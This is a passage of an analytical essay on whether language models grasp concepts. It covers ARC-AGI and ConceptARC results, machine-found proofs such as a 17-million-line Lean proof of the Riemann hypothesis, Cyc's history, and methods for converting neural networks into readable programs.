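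To compare the models with people, Mancoridis and colleagues only give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But people can know a rule without being able to use it. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Lampinen recalls that even good students in advanced mathematics classes often struggled to apply what they had learned earlier to a new subject such as calculus. A definition may therefore be a weaker keystone than Mancoridis and colleagues assume. When they added several correct classifications to the keystone, the models' later answers were only modestly better.

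Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports a similar gap for procedures. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals and worked through 9.9 and 9.11 as an example, but when asked directly which was larger, it chose 9.11. Zhang argues that the transformer design and training on next-word prediction give a model no way to use a description of a procedure to carry it out. Zhang predicts that larger models will have the same problem. However, a model that writes out the procedure before it answers can use the description, because the text becomes part of the input for the next steps. Zhang regards this as a workaround, but people do much the same when they follow a recipe.

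### Puzzles with unstated rules

In François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver has to work out each puzzle's rule only from a few pairs of coloured grids that show the same change, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles shouldn't help. The best entry in a 2020 competition was a symbolic program that tried combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, needs more steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 on ARC-AGI-1.

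ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version of ARC and 95.8% on the second. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set from the first version (Beger, Yi and colleagues, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025). But models may have been trained on many similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while working on a puzzle. ARC uses these colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on the solutions.

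The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make such practice less useful. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private, on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. The score for each level compares the number of actions that the AI took, a, with a typical number for people who completed the level, h:

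score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%, so a system that tries everything at random gets almost nothing. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

The leading models went from almost zero to nearly perfect scores within months. The figures for March come from the foundation's paper, those for May from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from the results page:

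| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

A model's score depends partly on how testers let it remember what has happened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. In an earlier, similar dispute over GPT-5.6, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings open to all customers but rejected software made for the benchmark. A low score may therefore reflect limited memory rather than a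 poor ability to infer rules.

People can solve 100% of the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The foundation kept only games that met this standard. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, but it cost much more. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, whereas the human testers received about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

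Astra also invented notation for some of the games. In one, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of particular colours. When it could run code, it wrote programs that predicted how a game would change and checked the predictions against what happened. This is good evidence that Astra had a model of the game's rules, and it fits Lampinen's view that networks use symbols as tools.

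A model with a high score on the private games can't have memorised them, but it may have practised heavily on similar ones, which outsiders can't easily check. Even then, it would have to work out each new game's rules. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also solve an ARC puzzle with an unintended rule that happens to fit. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) groups simpler puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside", which makes it easier to check whether a solver used the intended idea. Beger and colleagues asked models to solve 480 of these tasks and state their rules. They compared the results with unpublished data from the original ConceptARC study, in which people had solved the tasks and explained their rules.

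In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that encoded their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples by accident but gave the wrong answer for the test grid.

OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks, compared with 73% for people. In a version where o3 could run code, about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. This comparison is imperfect because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify 19% of the rules behind people's right answers, and because people saw pictures while the models got grids of numbers. A person who saw only numbers might also look for patterns in their size. The model might not have followed the rule it stated, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the stated rule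 matched the grid the model produced.

Scores can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received pictures and could run code, it produced the right grid for only 29.2% of tasks but stated the intended rule for 40%. It evidently recognised some concepts that it couldn't apply accurately to an image. An unintended rule also isn't evidence that a model lacks concepts. Gemini's rule used the concepts of shape, size and order, but these were the wrong ones for the task, so the rule didn't work on a new grid.

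Testing the same rule many times can reveal such mistakes without anyone interpreting what the model says. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%. If it had either grasped or missed each rule completely, these two percentages would be equal. If it had had a 63% chance of solving each grid, whatever the task, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of tasks. It probably found a general rule for some tasks, while for many others it probably either found a rule that covered only some cases or applied the right rule unreliably.

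The models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC tasks, which have been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. Some of the difference may come from training on the public tasks, but some of the new tasks may also be harder. Some learners may also need more than three examples. A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks after three examples of each, and in 58% after 24.

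They also found that Qwen3.5-27B's activation vectors grouped tasks by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, more than by concepts such as "inside". They haven't tested whether the model uses this grouping. The best closed models might be far more consistent. ARC Prize lists a newer Qwen model of the same size at 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, less than half of GPT-6.2's score.

### Problems that nobody had solved

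A model can't recall the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In 2026 a general-purpose language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. For example, one polynomial map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and another undoes it by turning (x, y) into (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, some polynomial map must undo the original one.

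The counterexample was short enough to announce in a tweet. Lampinen quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". Mathematicians had published a series of mistaken proofs of the conjecture, so a system that repeated what it had read would probably have said the conjecture was true. Another general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for around 80 years.

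These results refute the claim that language models can only reproduce answers from their training data. They also make Mirzadeh and colleagues' broader claim harder to defend, unless "pattern matching" includes most of what mathematicians do. But a solved problem doesn't show whether the model reached the idea through something like symbols, a learned sense of what might work or a long search. A list of successes is also weak evidence of reliability, because it leaves out the problems that a model tried and failed to solve.

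The reference condition is also unusually easy to meet in mathematics. The concept of a polynomial, like that of a knight in chess, may consist entirely of its role in inference. On Bender and Koller's view, a model that has mastered polynomials could still lack the concept of a coconut.

### Long answers and small slips

A model may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the concept. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Apple researchers, models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi. Alex Lawsen replied in a commentary that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. A tower of n rings takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 rings, and the models didn't have room to write out that many. The commentary also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

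The reply is right about the largest towers and the impossible puzzles. But the models began to fail at around eight rings, which take only 255 moves, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation. Small slips may also contribute. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would complete all 255 without an error only about 8% of the time. A test that accepts only a perfect list measures both whether a model has grasped the rule and how reliably it can keep applying it. A person who understood the puzzle might well make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves too.

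### Tests that people fail

People are also sensitive to changes that make no logical difference. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Checking whether the cards follow the rule requires turning over A and 7, but only about one person in ten chooses those two. Most people get it right in a version with the same logical form, where the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over a certain age.

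Lampinen argues that content influences people's and language models' logic in similar ways. He also notes that adults who are taught something new may generalise it systematically only 70 to 90% of the time. A lower score on unfamiliar wording doesn't show that a model has no concept of "if", because by that standard most people would have no such concept either. A fairer test gives people and models the same material under the same conditions, which few of these studies do.

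*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an AI that thinks like a person must match human accuracy and also make the kinds of mistakes people make. This is a sensible requirement for a model of the human mind, but a system could use and recombine a concept of containment while making mistakes that no person would make.

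### Programs with perfect scores

A symbolic program can pass many of these tests. The grammar that Lake and Baroni used to produce SCAN's answers gets every command right, including those with "jump", though its symbol JUMP has no connection to jumping. Mondorf and colleagues generated each of their tasks with a program that selects certain objects, such as those inside a rectangle, and changes them. That program solves all ten grids every time. Its selector tracks what lies inside a boundary on the grid, so it arguably represents containment there, but it couldn't detect containment outside the grid, such as tea in a cup.

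These programs succeed because people gave them the rules, whereas a model has to infer the rules from examples. Still, a perfect score doesn't establish that either kind of system meets the reference condition. Each test rules out something more specific:

| Test | What passing rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations, as in SCAN | Memory for whole phrases | Special practice at combining |
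| New names and numbers | Memory for particular answers | A method tied to familiar problems |
| Irrelevant clauses | Using every number in the problem | Practice at spotting such clauses |
| Changed rules, as in base 9 | A method that works only under the usual rules | Practice with the changed rules |
| Applying a defined concept | Merely repeating a definition | Whether the examples were familiar |
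| Private games in ARC-AGI-3 | Memory for those games | Heavy practice on similar games |
| Many grids for one rule | A rule that fits only a few examples | Whether people would use the same rule |
| Open mathematical problems | Recall of a known answer | How the model holds the concepts, and how reliably it uses them |

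## Which kind of system can people read and check at full size?

It makes more sense to compare the readability of symbolic programs and neural networks that have equal ability. Nobody can follow the billions of weights in a language model, but the model can write an essay or explain a joke. The four-line Prolog program about Ann's family can't do either, though anyone who learns the notation can follow it.

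Chess comes close to such a comparison. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, used to evaluate positions by readable rules that programmers had written, such as a penalty for an exposed king. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network that evaluated positions better than any rules programmers had been able to write, and by 2024 they had removed the handwritten rules altogether. The part that searches through possible moves is still ordinary code.

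"Readable" can also mean several things. A system is explicit if its steps are written out in terms of its subject, such as kings and pawns in a chess program. It is checkable if a person or a machine can verify that the whole system does what it should. It is understood if people can see why it works and predict what would happen if they changed it. Small programs often have all three properties, but large ones may have only some. A neural network's arithmetic is written out in full, but in numbers rather than in terms of its subject, so the network isn't explicit.

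### Whether the complexity comes from the world

Many people blame the design of neural networks for the difficulty of reading them, but others blame the subject matter. A system that can discuss whatever people write about needs facts such as that bread goes stale, that ice floats and that judges wear robes. A network learns these facts from training, and the code that trains it, which is fairly short and clear, doesn't contain them. Any other system that learned as much would also end up with an enormous store of unlabelled knowledge. On this view, which fits Wentworth's point about labels, replacing a trillion unlabelled numbers with a billion unlabelled rules would make the system very little easier to read.

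Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved a theorem in 2006 that gives the argument some mathematical support. In the theorem, the complexity of a sequence of zeroes and ones is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any program that predicts the next digit, a slightly longer program can run that predictor and always output the opposite digit, which produces a sequence that the predictor never gets right. So a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself.

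The theorem concerns the worst case, and facts in the world aren't selected to make a predictor fail. The theorem also doesn't imply that a complex system must be disorganised. An encyclopedia contains far more than anyone can remember, but a reader can still find the article on bread.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) that a complete symbolic program of the human mind would be too large and too tangled to check. At the time, some researchers hoped to write such a program for a whole person. Cherniak roughly estimated that an adult might have 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 general facts, 100,000 goals, 600,000 patterns for perception and movement, and over two million memories of particular events. That comes to about three million items, or between one and ten million allowing for error.

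If a fifth of the synapses in the cerebral cortex store ten million such items, each item gets about a million synapses, enough for 60 pages of text at one bit per synapse. Cherniak concluded that the mind's program would be at least 100 times as large as the software then planned for the American missile defence system, which was expected to need up to ten million lines of code.

Studies at the time found about one error in every 100 statements, even after proper testing. At that rate, the missile defence software alone would have had about 100,000 errors. Cherniak thought a program of the mind would be harder to check than its size suggests, for several reasons:

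- It would branch, so the number of possible paths through it would grow explosively. Even an ideal computer that checked one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton couldn't have finished the table for about 140 independent statements since the Big Bang.
- Its parts would depend on one another, because almost any belief can bear on any other. An error in one place could therefore spread, and programmers couldn't fully seal the parts off.
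- It would probably be a patchwork of special-purpose procedures, with no small set of principles behind it.

Cherniak argued that even if we had the correct program for the human mind, we might never be able to establish that it was correct. Cherniak's estimates are crude, but the points about structure don't depend on the exact numbers, and they also apply to a neural network that does everything a mind does. If Cherniak is right, choosing symbols over vectors wouldn't avoid this difficulty.

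### Large programs that people can maintain

Critics of this argument point out that programmers already manage very large systems. Game engines, which handle the physics, graphics and sound of video games, can have millions of lines of code. No programmer remembers all of it, but one who wants objects to fall more slowly can find the gravity variable in the physics module and change it. The change affects every falling object and shouldn't affect the sound. This works because programmers divide the work among modules, limit how the modules communicate and choose variables that correspond to things they care about.

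This is a good reply to the claim that size alone makes a system unreadable. It is weaker against the claim that the complexity comes from the world, because a game engine's designers decide what exists in its world. They can leave out stale bread, for example, but the designers of a program that has to work in a real kitchen can't.

Critics also argue that if interpretability succeeded completely, it would produce a readable program with the same abilities as the network, and that someone could in principle have written that program without training a network. On this argument, people who think nobody could write such a program that way should also expect interpretability to fail.

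A readable program can exist even if nobody could have found it directly. For example, a network that uses the common function max(0, x) can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, but the tree may be enormous, and the usual methods of building trees from data wouldn't find it. Training a network works even when nobody knows how to do the task, while a programmer who writes modules must first know a good deal about it.

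Both sides could accept a mixed design, in which programmers fix the main modules and the connections between them, and networks learn what goes inside each module. People would then know where to look for a system's plans or its knowledge of physics. But the modules might not stay separate, because training tends to use any connection that improves performance.

### Forty years of Cyc

The largest attempt to write down common sense by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its programmers wrote down facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that people stay dead once they die. Lenat hoped that with enough of this knowledge, Cyc could read and learn the rest on its own. According to Cherniak, Lenat estimated the project would take about 300 programmer-years over one decade.

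Building Cyc's 30 million assertions took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars over four decades, according to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, which is written as an obituary. The labour was almost seven times what Lenat first expected. Liu concludes that Cyc never became able to learn on its own and may never do so. Outsiders also had trouble judging its progress because the company behind it kept most of the system private and published few results on standard tests.

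Cyc's programmers divided its assertions into contexts called microtheories. The assertion that Dracula is a vampire belongs in one about fiction, and the assertion that vampires don't exist belongs in one about the real world. Each microtheory is supposed to be consistent, but different ones can contradict each other. Critics of Cherniak recommend this kind of modular design, which limits how far a contradiction can spread.

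In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus argued that people can trust even a long argument from Cyc because they can inspect every step and look up where each piece of knowledge came from. A language model can print reasons too, but they may have little to do with how it reached the answer, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine systems like Cyc with language models, and Marcus also favors a hybrid in his other work.

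They also acknowledged that a logical language that can express nearly everything people say in English makes general inference far too slow. Cyc's developers got around this by adding more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each of which handles certain kinds of problem quickly. The finished argument may be clear, but the process that finds it resembles the patchwork Cherniak predicted.

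Checking the steps of an explicit argument also doesn't show that its premises are true. An auditor can check that a conclusion follows from ten of Cyc's assertions, but nobody can check that all 30 million assertions are true, or that they include everything relevant. There is no agreed statement of what common sense contains to compare them with. MYCIN's developers also found that the meaning of a term can drift as more people write rules that use it.

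Cyc never matched a language model's range, so the fact that people can read its arguments doesn't show that they could read those of an equally capable symbolic system. Its history is strong evidence against writing common sense by hand, but weaker evidence against explicit knowledge in general, because what people can write in 2,000 person-years is tiny compared with the text language models learn from. Nobody has yet tested a system in which a machine writes explicit knowledge on that scale and people can find what they need in it.

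### A proof of 17 million lines

A machine has now produced an explicit mathematical proof about as long as Cyc. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that computers can check, and no ordinary paper came with it. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

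The proof passed every check within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already examined this statement, which is in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. The code has to compile without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
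3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step has to be valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of the checkers went through the full proof in under 28 minutes. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check and reports, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, which are the definitions and smaller results in the code, and that the only axioms they depend on are Lean's three standard ones.

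Cherniak doubted that anything like this could work. By 1988 the computer scientist David Parnas had seen proofs of correctness only for programs "well under 500 lines", and Cherniak argued that longer proofs would convince people less and less because they would become as unmanageable as the programs. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because nobody has to read the steps. People have to trust the short statement and the checkers, which are much smaller than the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the checkers have a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. That formal proof assumes set theory, so people still have to take something on trust, but very little of it concerns the 17 million lines.

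The check did not show why the hypothesis is true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs from that day by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about fluid flow that people could read came first, and the Riemann proof came last. Torres (2026) collects other reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought that distilling its ideas would take years. A writer at Quanta Magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

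Some philosophers think this matters to what a proof is. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out that following an ordinary proof gives a person a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. Ordinary proofs also contain ideas that mathematicians can share and use elsewhere. They are right that the Lean code didn't provide these things by itself. But "empty" is too strong, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true and have the code to study.

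A proof written for people can also fail where a long formal one succeeds. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. One mathematician had been reading it for months. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

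### Making the proof readable

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof. Rubinstein reports that it has two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The shortest description of something therefore isn't necessarily the easiest to follow. The compact edition passed all its checks too.

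Researchers also mapped the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components and links them to the original code. Its summary separates the difficult part, an estimate about sums over prime numbers, from the better understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. Computers checked some of the later steps separately, with the estimate as an assumption. A reader can therefore understand those steps without understanding the estimate, just as a programmer can change a game's physics code without studying its sound code.

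Explaining the estimate is harder. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. The guide is easier to understand than the Lean code, but the version of 22 November doesn't contain a complete proof because it reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

These efforts support the defenders of modular design more than Cherniak would have expected. The first version of the proof was far longer than necessary, and some of its difficulty came from the way it was written. But even the compact edition would fill more than a thousand pages and draws on a large part of modern number theory, and that difficulty comes from the subject.

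Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. The Riemann hypothesis has a short, exact statement, so a machine can check whether a proof establishes it. Nobody can write such a statement of what it means to understand ordinary conversation. This is a problem for both Cyc and language models, and making every step explicit doesn't solve it.

### Turning networks into programs

Some researchers hope to let a network learn a task and then convert what it learned into code. In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT did this automatically with a method called MIPS. They used small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The method works roughly as follows:

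1. It trains networks on a task and looks for the simplest one that succeeds.
2. It looks for a way to describe the hidden states as whole numbers or bits.
3. It tabulates how each state and input lead to the next state and output.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table, and prints them as a Python program.

To add binary numbers, for example, the network has to store whether to carry a 1. Its hidden states fall into groups that correspond to the two possibilities, and the method turns these groups into a variable in the program. Nobody has to specify the carry in advance, but a person has to recognise afterwards that the variable represents it.

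MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 didn't. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30. The tasks were all small, such as simple arithmetic on short lists. In a large language model, the states don't fall into a few neat groups, and a table of them would be impossibly long.

Dan Friedman and colleagues at Princeton (2023) avoided the search by restricting the network from the start. Their transformers keep each variable in its own part of the vector, and each attention head can read only certain variables and match them by a simple rule. After training, software converts the network into a Python program that does exactly the same thing. The method worked for sorting short lists, checking brackets and simple language tasks such as finding names in a sentence. But on some tasks accuracy fell as the lists got longer, and the programs became long enough to need debugging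 tools.

A 2025 study at OpenAI, led by Leo Gao, used a looser restriction. The researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining part of the model detected the opening mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and copied that information to the end of the text.

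Gao and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary models that predicted text about equally well, a comparison that arguments about readability usually lack. The parts needed for a task were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. At a given size, though, making a model sparser also made it less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers hadn't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and current language models have thousands of times as many.

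Other researchers work in the opposite direction, turning a program into a network. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. Because researchers know what such a network computes, they can test whether interpretability tools identify the computation correctly. The compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a tool that passes may still fail on a real model. Researchers later trained networks to follow a known program while keeping their weights more realistic. These networks also perform only small tasks, so a tool's failure on them is more informative than its success.

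### Whether the program is what the network computes

A program can have the same outputs as a network and work differently. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A programmer would write:

```
answer = (a + b) % 113
```

The network instead represents each number as an angle. For a few whole numbers k, it sets w = 2πk/113 and uses the identity

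cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

to find the cosine of the combined angle, with a similar identity for the sine. It then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right remainder. Adding the scores for several values of k makes the right answer stand out more clearly.

The one-line program is much easier to read, and a computer can compare it with the network on all 12,769 pairs of inputs. If they always agree, someone who only wants right answers can use the program instead. But the program would be little help in predicting what happens if someone damages one of the network's weights. It has no angles in it, so reading it can't show someone why the damage affects some sums more than others.

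Methods for turning networks into code differ in how well they show that the code matches the network's computation. Friedman's design guarantees that each program computes exactly what its network does. MIPS builds its program from the network's internal states, which is better evidence than matching outputs, but Michaud and colleagues scored the programs by whether they gave the right answers. For an addition network, a causal test would change the state that represents the carry and check that the network's next digit changes as the program predicts. Sutter and colleagues showed that such tests must limit how flexibly they map network states to program variables.

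For large models, a complete program isn't available to test. Even McCoy and colleagues' formula for GPT-OSS-20b leaves out the computation that assigns the roles.

Mathematicians have had a similar problem with written proofs and their Lean translations. Torres describes an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying written proof. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but doesn't establish that the written argument is correct. Similarly, extracting a correct program from a network doesn't establish that people understand the network.

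### Programs that language models write

A language model can also write a readable program to do a job in its place. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models propose changes to a program, runs each version, and keeps the ones that score best. One of its programs helps to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres. If a job needs a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the program gives that machine the score

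−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers machines with higher scores. A machine where the job would take half of each gets −3. One where it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory gets −5.25. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule avoids using up a machine's memory while most of its processor capacity sits idle.

Google reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. Engineers chose it over a neural network trained for the same job partly because they could read it, debug it and predict its behavior. This is the clearest case of a readable program beating a network on equal terms. The formula doesn't include a reason for weighting its four terms equally, though, just as MYCIN's tetracycline rule didn't mention teeth, so an engineer can see what the rule does and still not know why it works better than a similar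 one.

Job scheduling suits this approach because a short rule is enough and a simulator can score every attempt. For a larger task, a model might write millions of lines of code with helpful names and comments. People would then need to check that the names match what the code does, because names and comments can make a wrong program look clear too. McDermott warned programmers to check the names in their own programs in the same way.

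Formal proof offers a stronger guarantee. A model can write a program together with a Lean proof that the program has some property, and a checker can confirm the proof, so people don't have to trust the model. In May 2025, the best model on Verina, a test of this skill, wrote a correct proof in only 3.6% of cases when given one attempt. Models have since become much better at writing long proofs, as Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows.

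The remaining difficulty is stating the right property. A specification of sorting has to require that the output list be in order and that it contain the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. People can read and correct two conditions like these. But for a program meant to give good medical advice, they would have to write down what good advice is, the kind of knowledge that MYCIN's developers found so hard to put into rules.
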